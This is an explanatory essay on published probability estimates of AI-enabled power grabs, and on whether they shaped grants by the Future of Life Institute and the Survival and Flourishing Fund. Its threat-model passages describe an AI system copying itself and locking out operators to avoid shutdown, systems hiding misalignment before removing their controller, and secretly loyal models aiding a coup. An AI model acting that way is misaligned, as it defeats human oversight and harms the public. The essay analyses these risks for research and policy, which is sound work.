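# How estimates of power grab risk reshaped AI safety funding and career advice

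## Human power grabs as a separate AI risk, and how priorities are set

In an AI-enabled power grab, one person or a small group uses artificial intelligence to seize control of a government or another powerful institution. The idea comes from AI safety, a field whose researchers, funders and advisers try to prevent large-scale harm from advanced AI. For most of the field's history, they worried mainly that people would build systems more capable than humans, fail to give them the right goals, and lose control of them. Between 2023 and 2026, part of the field began to treat power grabs by people as a separate problem, with dedicated research, grants and career advice.

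### The terms

The older worry is called AI takeover. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the phrase for cases where AI systems actively seize power and leave humanity without it. For example, a system that runs a company's supply chain might work out that its operators may switch it off, copy itself to machines they don't control and lock them out. The usual argument for concern is that money, computers and political influence help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals has a reason to collect them whatever its goals are, and that nobody has a dependable way to give a very capable system the goals its developers intended. A system whose goals come out wrong is called misaligned. Joseph Carlsmith developed this into a six-premise argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Its conclusion is an existential catastrophe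 by 2070, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

In a power grab, the danger comes from the person controlling the AI, and the AI itself may work exactly as that person wishes. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how people who build or control advanced AI could use it to take over whole economies, militaries and governments. The target can also be smaller than a state, as when a chief executive replaces his staff with obedient AI systems and uses them to cut his board out of every decision.

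Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, defines an AI-enabled coup as an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group using advanced AI. For example, a president whose army has replaced its soldiers with robots that put his orders above the law could order them to shut down the legislature. Coups can also be gradual. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Davidson distinguished military coups from executive coups, in which a sitting leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains. His case study was Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. That coup has no clear date, which makes the probability of such events harder to estimate.

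Extreme power concentration is broader still. It means that a small group of humans has vast unchecked power over everyone else, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists great wealth and control of information as ways to get there alongside power grabs. In the article's fictional scenario, a company named Apex AI wins seats on a US government council that oversees AI and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035, Apex's systems draft most of the proposals and filter what the other members read. Its executives could seize the council outright but don't need to. Conversely, a successful coup in one country would not yet amount to extreme power concentration, because no government today makes all of the world's important decisions.

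Finally, in gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without anyone having to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which named this risk, argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to keep its citizens content or represented.

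These categories overlap. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, contrasts their slow pace with a sudden AI takeover. A power grab, whether fast or slow, differs from AI takeover in who ends up in charge. Gradual disempowerment and extreme power concentration share many economic causes, but gradual disempowerment can end with no humans in power, while extreme power concentration, as 80,000 Hours defines it, always leaves a few.

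Human and AI takeover are also hard to separate. Forethought considers it possible that a ruler stages a successful coup with AI systems that have hidden their misalignment from him, and that the systems later remove him. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, thought that coup attempts would make this very easy, because the plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and can't readily use other humans to keep it in check. An estimate of the probability of a human power grab alone, rather than of AI catastrophe in total, depends on whether the estimator counts this scenario as a human power grab or an AI takeover.

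### Why misalignment and misuse seemed to cover everything

For years the field divided AI risks into accidents and misuse, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called a prevailing approach in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. By 2025 misalignment had become the most feared kind of accident, and Kulveit and colleagues found that discussion still focused largely on two scenarios: misaligned systems abruptly trying to seize power, and deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and novel bioweapons.

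The case of the president with the robots technically counts as misuse, if misuse means intentionally using AI to do harm. Some people did classify it that way or close to it. Bales, for instance, mentions a human group seizing power through AI as one possible route to disempowerment and cites a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks for it, then moves on to his own subject. People had therefore thought of the risk, but attention and remedies went mostly to other risks.

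The person misusing AI for phishing, deepfakes or homemade drone bombs was usually assumed to be a criminal or terrorist outside the institutions that build and govern AI. The natural remedies are to keep dangerous capabilities away from such people and to punish those who abuse them. Neither does much about a head of state or the boss of an AI company, who already has legitimate access and may have a say over whoever would do the punishing. 80,000 Hours grants that restricting access further could be very good for preventing catastrophic misuse, but warns that, done badly, it could leave only a few executives or officials with the most powerful systems.

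Alignment research leaves a similar gap. If it succeeds in the narrow sense that AI systems reliably do what their controllers want, a controller who wants to rule the country can rely on them to help. Forethought argues that the risk exists whether or not developers solve alignment, since a plotter might also unwittingly rely on systems that only pretend to be loyal. Obvious misalignment would probably deter plotters. Still, the two problems overlap in practice. An alignment audit, in which investigators test a model for hidden objectives, can in principle detect both goals that arose by accident and a secret loyalty, a disposition that someone deliberately trained into the model to serve a particular person or group.

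How people described the bad outcome may also have mattered. Bales separates three kinds of human disempowerment: domination, where someone holds illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people can no longer build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity as a species loses its influence over the course of civilisation. He notes that much of the takeover literature centres on disenfranchisement. But a single human dictator's influence is still human influence, so humanity would remain enfranchised under a dictator even if nearly every individual were powerless. A researcher who looks only for the loss of human control would not count that dictatorship as a case of it.

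Some writers tried to add a third category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's incentives and the competition between them. It suits situations where one person behaving better would barely reduce the danger. This perspective fits gradual disempowerment better than coups, because one person's choice matters a great deal in a coup, even if structure determines whether that person ever gets the chance. *Alignment is not all you need*, a LessWrong post, addresses power grabs more directly, warning that whoever gets advanced AI first could gain permanent military, economic or political dominance.

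### Older roots

Worry about permanent tyranny predates this work, and some of it developed close to AI safety. One strand concerns stable totalitarianism, a regime of total control that never falls, which 80,000 Hours covers in a profile separate from its article on power concentration. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann wrote about malevolent actors and the long-term risks they pose, and later literature adopted the idea that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined whether advanced AI could fix a set of values or institutions in place for a very long time. 80,000 Hours draws on all three strands. Dictators have always died eventually, their subjects could strike or revolt, and foreign rivals could bring them down. But a government run by AI might carry on a dead ruler's aims, workers in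 a fully automated economy would have no needed labour to withhold, and a single world power would have no rivals. The work of 2025 mostly added an account of how a small group could get into that position, including in an established democracy.

### The organisations

Several organisations recur in this history. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It publishes problem profiles, which are articles that each assess a world problem as a career focus, and ranks the problems by how pressing it thinks they are. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society should handle the arrival of very advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns and makes grants on extreme risks from technology, especially AI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and directs grants. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself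 Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a grantmaker and one of the largest funders of AI safety.

These organisations have ties to one another. Davidson, now at Forethought, previously worked at Open Philanthropy and at the UK's AI Security Institute. Hadshar, his co-author on the coup report, also wrote the 80,000 Hours article on extreme power concentration, and that article links to a Forethought form for readers who want to help. When two of these organisations agree that power grabs deserve more attention, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

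### How a problem gets its priority

80,000 Hours and many funders in this field compare problems by scale (how bad the problem is), neglectedness (how few people and how little money already go to it) and solvability (how much extra work would help).

Let *p* be the probability of the bad outcome and *S* its severity, so that the expected loss is *p* × *S*. Let *R* be the resources already committed to preventing it. Let *T*, for tractability, be the percentage by which *p* falls when *R* grows by one per cent. One extra unit of money or labour enlarges the existing effort by a fraction 1/*R*, which lowers the probability by a fraction *T*/*R*, which is an absolute fall of *p* × *T*/*R*. Multiply by the severity and the value of the extra unit is

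V = (p × S × T) / R

Scale is *p* × *S*, solvability is *T*, and dividing by *R* accounts for neglectedness. The formula holds for small additions to the effort, but a large programme would have diminishing returns, and *T* would change as the programme grew.

A published probability enters the formula only as *p*, and the value of extra work is proportional to it. If two funders agree on everything else but one thinks a power grab is ten times as likely, that funder should value the same grant ten times as highly. But a low probability doesn't necessarily mean a low priority, because a risk that is a tenth as likely as another still ranks higher if it gets a hundredth of the money and the other terms match.

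The other terms, such as severity, are even less certain than *p*. 80,000 Hours thinks extreme power concentration could bring tyranny and would be hard to reverse, but concedes that a secure ruler might allow general abundance and would have less reason for repression. It does not think human power concentration is obviously much better or worse than AI power concentration. Davidson has published an essay titled *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. People who agree on the probability of a power grab can therefore still disagree widely about how valuable it is to prevent one.

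Few people have tried to reduce the risk of power grabs, so estimates of tractability are mostly guesswork, and the work could make the problem worse. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which makes a power grab by a company harder but could make one by officials easier. Publicity about the danger could also give ideas to the people most tempted to seize power. The organisation ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but for reasons like these it advises most readers, for now, to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly.

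The size of *R* depends almost entirely on which work it includes. Courts, legislatures, universities and much of civil society already work against the concentration of power, and if *R* includes their budgets, the problem is not neglected. If *R* includes only work on extreme concentration driven by AI, it is far smaller, since 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people doing that work at a handful of organisations. Switching from the broad definition to the narrow one multiplies *V* enormously, even if every probability estimate stays the same.

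So a funder can start spending on power grabs without changing its estimate of *p*, because the outcome now looks worse or because it has noticed how few people work on the problem. It might also act because the news made the danger vivid or because a trusted colleague proposed a project. An estimate published in the same year as a grant is weak evidence that the estimate caused the grant. Better evidence would be an estimate that came before the grant, a decision-maker who cited it, and some sign that a different estimate would have changed the decision. Did the probabilities published between 2023 and 2026 change funding and career advice, or did those change for other reasons?

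## What probabilities were given, 2023 to 2026

Very few people have published a probability for a human power grab alone. Tom Davidson gave one of the two well-known estimates in two podcast interviews in summer 2025, and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave the other that October. Far more people have published a number for AI takeover or for AI catastrophe in general, and readers can easily mistake part of those totals for an estimate of power grabs, as with Paul Christiano's numbers from April 2023.

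### Christiano's list, April 2023

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote out his probabilities for several outcomes after people misread figures he had quoted on a podcast. He put the probability of a global AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He defined powerful AI as systems good enough to make human labour obsolete, so the ten years start whenever such systems are built.

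Subtract one from the other and 24 percentage points remain, in which the future goes permanently wrong but AI systems don't take over. It is tempting to read those 24 points as the probability that people do the damage, perhaps by setting up a dictatorship. But Christiano listed what they contain. Nine points are for most humans dying for reasons other than takeover, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. Fifteen are for humanity messing things up in some other way while technology changes very fast, and his examples were driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. So the total is

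46 = 22 + 9 + 15

A lasting dictatorship would count as a permanent dystopia, one of three examples Christiano gave of what the 15 percentage points cover. He didn't say how many of those points he assigned to it.

The 24 points aren't an upper limit on the risk of a power grab either, because power grabs could also fall within the 22% or outside Christiano's 46% total. A coup that collapses after twenty years is a power grab, but it isn't irreversible, so it falls outside the 46%. If a ruler seizes a country using AI systems that later remove him and everyone else from power, that outcome probably belongs in the 22%.

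People also disagree about whether dictatorship counts as irreversible. One commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post about the list, argued that even a thousand years under a "Cyber-Caligula" wouldn't count, because the long-run future would still almost certainly be utopian. The same commenter thought an oligarchy kept stable by AI was much more likely. Someone who accepts the first argument would exclude many dictatorships from the 46% without thinking them any less likely.

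Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He said that only one number had much to do with his job, the 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over. The other 7% of the 22% is for later systems built by AI. He didn't recommend deferring to the 15%, still less to his other numbers.

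Small changes of wording also moved Paul Christiano's answers a lot. Futurism reported that he told the *Bankless* podcast there was maybe a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead. His list gives 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover and 22% for a takeover with or without those deaths. These figures are consistent, but comparing the podcast's 10–20% with the list's 22% could wrongly suggest that he had become more worried within weeks.

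He also assumed in his estimates that people would try to prevent the bad outcomes. He put the chance that human-built AI systems take over at 15%, but at about 50% if no one tried to avoid takeover. This makes such figures harder to use for setting budgets, because a forecaster who expects funders to respond will give a lower number than one who expects them to do nothing.

### Davidson's 10%, July and August 2025

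The first of Davidson's two interviews came out on 17 July 2025 as Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). The host, Gus Docker, asked him about the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. Davidson called the risk high and guessed "10% or something" for the United States, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He said his guess would be around 2% if he ignored AI and looked only at existing political trends.

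He gave reasons for the 10% in that interview, but no calculation. He expected AI to keep improving quickly and then to speed up. He saw no interest in the US in regulating AI companies, and thought the country was doing a poor job of constraining its president. He worries most about company leaders and the executive branch, so he expected the warning signs to get worse, with no new transparency to compensate.

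Docker then asked about the next five years. Davidson gave no number, although the institute's list of chapters includes his "risk estimates for the next 5 and 30 years". He said the question was tough and that there was a risk, but that he would see none if AI couldn't speed up AI research. In his example, AI automates that research within three years, a few people control superintelligent systems a year later, and in the fifth year they use those systems to seize power, through politics or with robot soldiers.

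Davidson doesn't expect the risk to be spread evenly over the 30 years, so dividing it up won't give a reliable five-year figure. An evenly spread risk of 10% would come to about 0.35% a year, or 1.7% over five years. He thinks the danger will probably appear and then either lead to a coup or pass within about four years, too quickly for an election to make a difference. After that, he thinks, a society could give its government and military AI systems that maintain a balance of power, making coups that most people oppose almost impossible. On this view, the five-year risk depends mostly on whether the dangerous period begins within those five years.

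Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, summarised Davidson's estimate as roughly 10% over 30 years, "up from a baseline of perhaps 2% without AI". The estimate was for the United States, which the summary omits. Davidson was comparing the same 30 years with and without AI, and he thinks AI makes a coup about five times as likely. "Up from" could be misread as meaning that the risk, or Davidson's opinion of it, had grown fivefold over time.

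In the second interview, on AXRP in August, Daniel Filan asked Davidson how high the risk was that the United States would suffer an AI-enabled coup. Davidson said that if he had to pluck a number, he'd say 10%, "but it's very made up", and that his number for AI takeover was about the same. Neither mentioned a time period. When Filan asked why the number wasn't higher or lower, Davidson gave the closest thing to a derivation that anyone has published for a separate estimate.

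He started by saying it was fairly likely that a very small number of companies would develop superintelligent AI, that the government could gain a lot of control over how they used it, and that if it didn't try, power would stay concentrated in companies whose chief executives face few effective checks. He also thought it quite likely that those executives would want somewhat more influence, and said that Elon Musk was already altering the prompts of his company's chatbot, Grok, to promote political views Musk liked.

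Then he turned to the harder steps. At some point, somebody has to do something really egregious, such as training a secret loyalty into a system, and may find it a step too far, or may find that the world has woken up and put checks in the way. The plan also has to work. The loyalty must spread into the military's systems, and the plotter must be confident that the AI isn't secretly misaligned. Davidson didn't think steps like these were more likely than not, and suggested two of them at 40% each:

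0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

That's 16%, but Davidson had said 10%. The simplest way to reconcile the two figures is to treat the likely steps as less than certain. Three such steps at 85% each would multiply to about 0.61, and 0.16 × 0.61 is about 0.10. But Davidson gave no numbers for those steps and described the whole estimate as a rough range, so the gap may not need explaining.

The product is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Two steps at 30% give 9%, while two at 50% give 25%, and few people could justify choosing 40% over either 30% or 50%. The second number must also be the probability that an attempt succeeds. A careful plotter would wait for good odds, so actual attempts might be much more likely to succeed than a plot launched at a random moment, but they would also be rarer.

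While working this out, Davidson reconsidered the total. A coup could come from an AI company or from the executive branch, and he said that "maybe you actually just want to add those up". If each route had a 16% probability, the sum would be 32%, or 29% if the two were independent and both could happen. At 10% each, the sum would be 20%, or 19% with the same correction.

Whether adding is right depends on what the first calculation covered. The egregious step Davidson mentioned was a secret loyalty, which mainly a company would need. Earlier in the interview he said a president normally wouldn't need one, because a president could openly insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. So the executive route probably deserves its own calculation, with less weight on technical difficulties and more on politics. But the likely steps included government control of AI, and if Davidson already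 had both routes in mind, adding them would count the same coups twice. He didn't settle the question or change his answer. His 10% is good evidence that he doesn't think the risk is one in a thousand, but it's little help in distinguishing 10% from 20%.

The figure also covers only the United States. Davidson thought that China and Russia were at very large risk of an executive coup in the long run, because their leaders are already at least halfway there, but he gave no percentage. He added that in China a coup might amount to entrenching the existing system. The risk of an AI-enabled coup somewhere in the world must therefore be higher than his number for the United States. Taking over the whole world is a separate event. According to the post that launched the Forethought report, someone with that ambition might do best to stage a coup first in the United States, or whichever country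 leads on superhuman AI, and then expand from there. An American coup is therefore a plausible first step toward world takeover, but the later steps could fail.

In the same AXRP interview, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as maybe the second most important AI risk, behind AI takeover. But because coups were more neglected, he thought extra work on them was worth more than extra work on takeover. He gave the two risks about the same probability, so *p* can't explain either ranking. He must have thought takeover was worse, or at least more important in some way other than its likelihood, and that the much smaller *R* for coups in the formula for *V* outweighed that difference.

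### The AI Futures Project's range, October 2025

The second separate estimate comes from a piece of fiction, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025). The head of a company called OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside, so he has an AI system secretly train the company's other models to be loyal to him. The models pass the loyalty on to their successors, the government adopts them, and within a few years he is the real power behind an ineffectual president.

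In the introduction, the AI Futures Project team gives guesses of 2% to 20% for the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming no AI takeover happens. The context makes clear that this means dictator of the world. The guesses have no time limit, and the team adds that the probability would be higher if it included small groups.

The range shows how far the members disagree rather than one forecaster's margin of error. One member thinks a dictatorship of this kind is ten times as likely as another does, and *V* would differ by the same factor. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Luisa Rodriguez introduces in an interview as the group's founder, presumably has an estimate within the range, but the post doesn't say who gave which number or how they arrived at it.

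The condition matters a great deal. To turn the team's figure into an overall probability, multiply it by the probability that AI takeover doesn't happen:

P(dictator) = P(dictator, given no AI takeover) × (1 − P(AI takeover))

With Christiano's 22% for AI takeover, the range shrinks slightly, to between 1.6% and 15.6%. Someone who thinks AI takeover is 90% likely would get 0.2% to 2%. Two people who agree about how ambitious chief executives are and how weak the checks on them are can therefore give overall figures that differ by a factor of eight because they disagree about alignment. Strictly, the same person should supply both numbers, so combining Christiano's with the team's only shows the size of the effect. The condition also excludes the case in which an executive seizes power and his AI systems then turn on him.

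The story depends on several assumptions. Developers solve alignment in time, but nobody can check an AI system's goals with confidence, so nobody catches the coup. One company is far ahead of the rest, and its boss is hungry for power. The team admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, since it's hard to see how developers could give AI systems the right goals if they can't tell what goals the systems have. The team also says that safety researchers at the leading companies tend to be more pessimistic about alignment than the story requires. The only stated condition on the 2–20% estimate, though, is that AI takeover doesn't happen, so the team members should already have allowed for the chance that the leading company has close rivals or a boss who isn't hungry for power.

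The team also thinks a takeover by a chief executive becomes less likely if alignment turns out to be so hard that the government has to coordinate a slowdown, because officials would be watching what happens inside the company. And an executive can't easily distinguish a loyal AI from one that is using him, which might put him off trying to take over.

One reader of the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* thought the story made political manipulation too effective. The reader doubted that boosting the executive's image and tilting social media could multiply his odds by more than ten (a Bayes factor above ten). If his chance without secretly loyal AI is 0.1%, a factor of ten raises it to only about 1%. His chance would have to start at about 2.4% to reach 20%, the top of the team's range.

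The disagreement is mostly about the starting point, which the reader took to be very small. The reader had low confidence in this guess and admitted not knowing how hard it is to shift the balance of power through social media. The guess also leaves out other methods. In the story, the executive's AI hid weaknesses in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, which he could probably use for a military coup if persuasion failed.

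### Figures for other events

A separate estimate of power grab risk can be added to a forecaster's figure for AI takeover without double counting only if that figure excludes power grabs. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, and excludes systems that some human group controls. A figure based on that definition leaves out ordinary power grabs, so the two can be added. Other forecasters rarely say whether their figures include power grabs, which makes adding a separate estimate difficult.

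The risks of human takeover and AI takeover affect each other, even when they are clearly defined. One commenter on Forethought's report thought that coup attempts would help misaligned systems, and concluded that a higher chance of human takeover mostly reduces the chance of no takeover rather than the chance of AI takeover. If that's right, preventing coup attempts would also prevent some AI takeovers, and an estimate of successful human coups alone would understate the benefit.

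Coup estimates also leave out slower ways of losing a democracy. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Rose Hadshar, describes Hadshar's view that AI could bring extreme power concentration without a coup or any dramatic end of democracy. Davidson's 10% would leave out at least some of those futures, but it would include a coup that never spread beyond the United States. So even if his estimate is right, the probability of the problem that 80,000 Hours ranks could be higher or lower.

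Prediction markets add little so far. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* has shown a probability of 34%, but only five people had traded on it, and it covers disempowerment caused by AI regardless of who benefits, so it doesn't measure the risk of a power grab. It comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study that looked for questions whose answers would be most informative to experts about catastrophic AI risk, and such questions need not be about catastrophes themselves. The February 2026 surveys of AI safety leaders produced a median for extinction or disempowerment, which also doesn't separate out power grabs by people.

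Several other people who have thought hard about human takeover have no well-known separate estimate for it. They include Davidson's co-authors Hadshar and Finnveden, as well as Shulman, the philosopher William MacAskill and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. They may well have private estimates that colleagues may know, but a grantmaker outside their circle couldn't have used those.

### Did the estimates rise?

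These are the main figures in order of date.

| Date | Source | Event | Place and period | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Christiano | AI takeover | World, mostly within ten years of powerful AI | 22% | Personal judgement |
| April 2023 | Christiano | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | World, within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | Sum of 22%, 9% and 15% |
| July 2025 | Davidson, Future of Life Institute | AI-enabled coup | United States, 30 years | About 10% | Personal judgement; about 2% ignoring AI |
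| August 2025 | Davidson, AXRP | AI-enabled coup | United States, no period | About 10% | Rough chain with two steps at 40% |
| October 2025 | AI Futures Project | Chief executive uses AI to become dictator, given no AI takeover | World, no period | 2–20% | Spread of team members' guesses |

To show that estimates rose, the same person or panel must answer the same question twice and give a higher number the second time. This has happened with AI takeover. In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate for the same event and deadline to more than 10%.

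None of the published figures for power grabs form such a pair. Davidson's two interviews come closest. Davidson answered 10% in both, a month apart and about the United States, but one question had a 30-year limit and the other had none. That difference might not matter much to someone who expects the dangerous period to end well within 30 years.

The other comparisons are worse. Davidson's 2% and 10% cover the same 30 years, but only the 10% includes AI. His 10% and the AI Futures Project's 20% differ in forecaster, culprit, country and condition, and comparing them ignores the project team member who said 2%. Comparing Christiano's 2023 estimate of 22% for AI takeover with Davidson's 2025 estimate of 10% would just as easily suggest that the field had become less worried.

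Future surveys that aim to measure a trend should also use a fixed end date. Docker asked about "the next 30 years" in 2025, so his window ended in 2055. If he asked again in 2027, it would end in 2057. If the dangerous period came in the 2030s, both windows would include it, and a forecaster could give the same answer twice despite having become much more worried about the next five years.

Some people have argued that the risk rose without giving a number. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. It considers Forethought's scenario in which plotters hack autonomous military systems during a constitutional crisis, disabling some and seizing others. Past coups have needed few troops when nobody else moved to stop them, so plotters might not have to capture every system. According to the post, Mythos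 is the first model that makes this feel like a near-term threat. That's a fair reason to raise one's estimate of the hacking step, but the scenario also requires armed forces to have widely deployed fully autonomous systems, and better hacking doesn't bring that any closer. Because the post doesn't give probabilities from before and after Mythos, readers can't tell whether the author's overall estimate moved by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points.

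The number of people willing to give a figure did rise. Christiano's 2023 list had no entry for a human power grab. By the end of 2025, one named researcher and several unnamed members of one team had estimated its probability. This is a small group and not a random sample, since people who think a risk is negligible seldom write reports or scenarios about it.

The two estimates are based on much the same account of how a coup would work. Kastner thanks Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for feedback and says that the scenario draws heavily on their report. The team members may have reached their numbers independently, and the tenfold spread suggests that they didn't simply copy Davidson's. But if the shared account is wrong, both estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

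## The first dedicated grants: the Future of Life Institute's 2024 programme

The earliest known public grant programme on AI-driven power concentration opened in summer 2024, about a year before Davidson gave his 10% estimate. The Future of Life Institute announced it on 1 August in a newsletter, *New $4 million grants program!*, offering up to $4 million. A Northwestern University notice for researchers, *Future of Life Institute's "How to Mitigate AI-Driven Power Concentration"*, gave the application deadline as 15 September, but the institute later moved it to 31 October. The institute funded 13 projects and published notices of the grants in July 2025.

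The Future of Life Institute spent about $8.4 million on grants in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), so the programme's $4 million ceiling was equal to nearly half of that year's grant spending. The institute raised only about $85,000 that year and paid for almost everything from its endowment, which came from an unconditional gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It therefore didn't have to persuade an outside donor that power concentration was likely enough to justify spending $4 million.

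### The institute's reasons

In the call, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the Future of Life Institute wrote that AI development was "on course to concentrate power" in very few hands. It described three kinds of power: owning a decisive share of the world's money, labour or materials; controlling what people see and hear; and having a firm grip on political authority. 80,000 Hours later organised its own article around much the same three kinds.

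The institute then described how this could go wrong. A government might use AI for surveillance and for manipulating online discussion until democracy collapsed. AI companies might become monopolies more powerful than elected governments, with whole industries dependent on them. In the last scenario, superintelligent systems take over existing institutions and keep gathering resources for their own ends, leaving no human in charge. The institute treated this kind of AI takeover as one more way for power to become concentrated, so it hadn't fully separated the two risks.

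The institute gave no probability for any of these outcomes. It presented concentration of power as already under way and said it would continue unless somebody intervened, and a percentage adds little to such a claim. The claim also covers far more than coups. A lasting monopoly on AI services would count, and many people who think a coup in Washington is very unlikely can easily imagine one.

Some of the motivation was openly political. Emilia Javorsky directs the institute's Futures Program, which ran the call. In the institute's July 2024 announcement, *FLI announces 16 grants for problem-solving AI*, she said that AI should empower people everywhere, "not further concentrate power within a handful of billionaires". That view doesn't depend on a forecast of a power grab.

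The programme's suggested topics included publicly controlled AI, AI assistants loyal to individual users as a counterweight to companies, new ways to redistribute income, and legal remedies for abuses by AI companies. Military coups and secret loyalties weren't on the list, though applicants could propose other subjects. The institute discouraged projects that merely pushed for stronger use of existing anti-monopoly tools, as well as projects that would probably transfer power to AI systems.

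After the awards, the institute said its initial goal had been to find out who was working on the problem and how, and to fund promising projects. In terms of the formula for *V*, it was trying to learn about *R*, the existing effort, and *T*, the chance that more effort would help. That information can be worth paying for over a wide range of values of *p*.

### What the money paid for

The project closest to the later work on coups was an index of authoritarian risk from AI. The institute recommended $157,565 for it in a grant notice, *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025). Keir Reid, who led the project, had studied stable totalitarianism at the Cambridge initiative, according to *Keir Reid*, a staff profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. His team planned to measure how AI helps concentrate power under every type of government, including mature democracies, and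 to document its role in making countries more autocratic.

Such an index could show that one country is in more danger than another, or than it was last year, but it couldn't by itself establish whether the danger is 2% or 10%. Turning scores into probabilities would take a record of past AI-enabled power grabs to compare them with, and no such record exists. The finished index doesn't seem to be public yet.

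Another grantee, Formation Research, did set out to produce probabilities. It planned a model to forecast how likely power structures are to become locked in under various scenarios, and a test of how much particular AI systems add to that risk. The Future of Life Institute was paying for forecasts, which suggests that it either had none it could use or wasn't satisfied with those it had.

The grant to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on AI risk, paid for a further call for proposals on open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. This spreads AI beyond a few companies, but it also lets users fine-tune a model, training it a little further on their own examples, until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The Center would invite research on safeguards that survive such tampering.

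If the research worked, developers would have a weaker excuse for keeping their best models to themselves. Developers would still have to choose to release those models, and the released models would have to be good enough to offset whatever the leading companies kept. The institute had doubts about this route, pointing out in the call that the big technology companies had gained enormous power even though most core technology products have open-source alternatives.

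Other funders want the same research for a different reason. AISF, a fund for AI safety research, asked for tamper-resistant models in a call about biosecurity, because bad actors might otherwise modify a model to do harm. It planned grants of $350,000 to $600,000 across its biosecurity and cybersecurity topics. So an experiment on tamper resistance might count as work against power concentration or bioweapons, depending on who funds it.

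The $1,661,750 grant to OpenMined, announced in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025), is the most surprising. The institute had told applicants to expect $100,000 to $500,000 per project. This award was more than three times the top of that range and about 42% of the $4 million. OpenMined would build a prototype system for the owners of data that AI companies want, such as news organisations and research institutions. The owners keep the data on their own machines, which process each query an AI company sends, and the company pays for the answer. Because the owners decide how their data may be used, they can bargain with AI companies instead of suing them or blocking access.

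That might well shift some money and influence away from AI companies. It would do very little about a president with an obedient robot army, or a chief executive whose models are secretly loyal to him. This project's large share of the money suggests that coups were not the institute's main worry.

Several other grants funded investigations. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* received $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain influence in politics, information and military systems (Future of Life Institute, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025). CalMatters and The Markup, two non-profit newsrooms, planned to extend their tools for tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Another project would review the laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance, drawing on research into emergency powers, and map the most likely ways for power to become concentrated.

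The institute has described nine of the 13 projects. Of these, only the index, the lock-in forecasts and the surveillance review are mainly about someone seizing or entrenching political power. The rest deal with the economic and informational influence of AI companies, online manipulation before elections, or conditions for releasing models safely.

### Freedom and fairness at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

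The Survival and Flourishing Fund moved in a similar direction in 2024, when it created two special grant tracks called Freedom and Fairness. It ran them again in 2025 alongside its main track. The fund runs its grant rounds with the investor Jaan Tallinn, who supplied the money for the 2025 round. Tallinn also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, so the two funders' interest in the subject isn't independent.

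The fund gave reasons much like the institute's. Under Freedom, it warned that AI could concentrate authority in governments or companies that suppress speech, hoard resources and perpetuate tyranny. Under Fairness, it raised the concern that wealth and power would go to a privileged few while everyone else bore the risks. It said leading experts consider AI an extinction-level threat, but gave no probability for tyranny.

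The fund also used separate tracks so that people who strongly hold each value could evaluate the applications. It thought that freedom currently sounds right-wing and fairness left-wing, and that seeking bipartisan consensus can leave both without enough support. This reason concerns who should choose the grants, and it would apply whether the risk of tyranny was 1% or 50%.

The fund published the results in *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. It also computed a set of recommendations by averaging the views of its evaluators, whom it calls recommenders.

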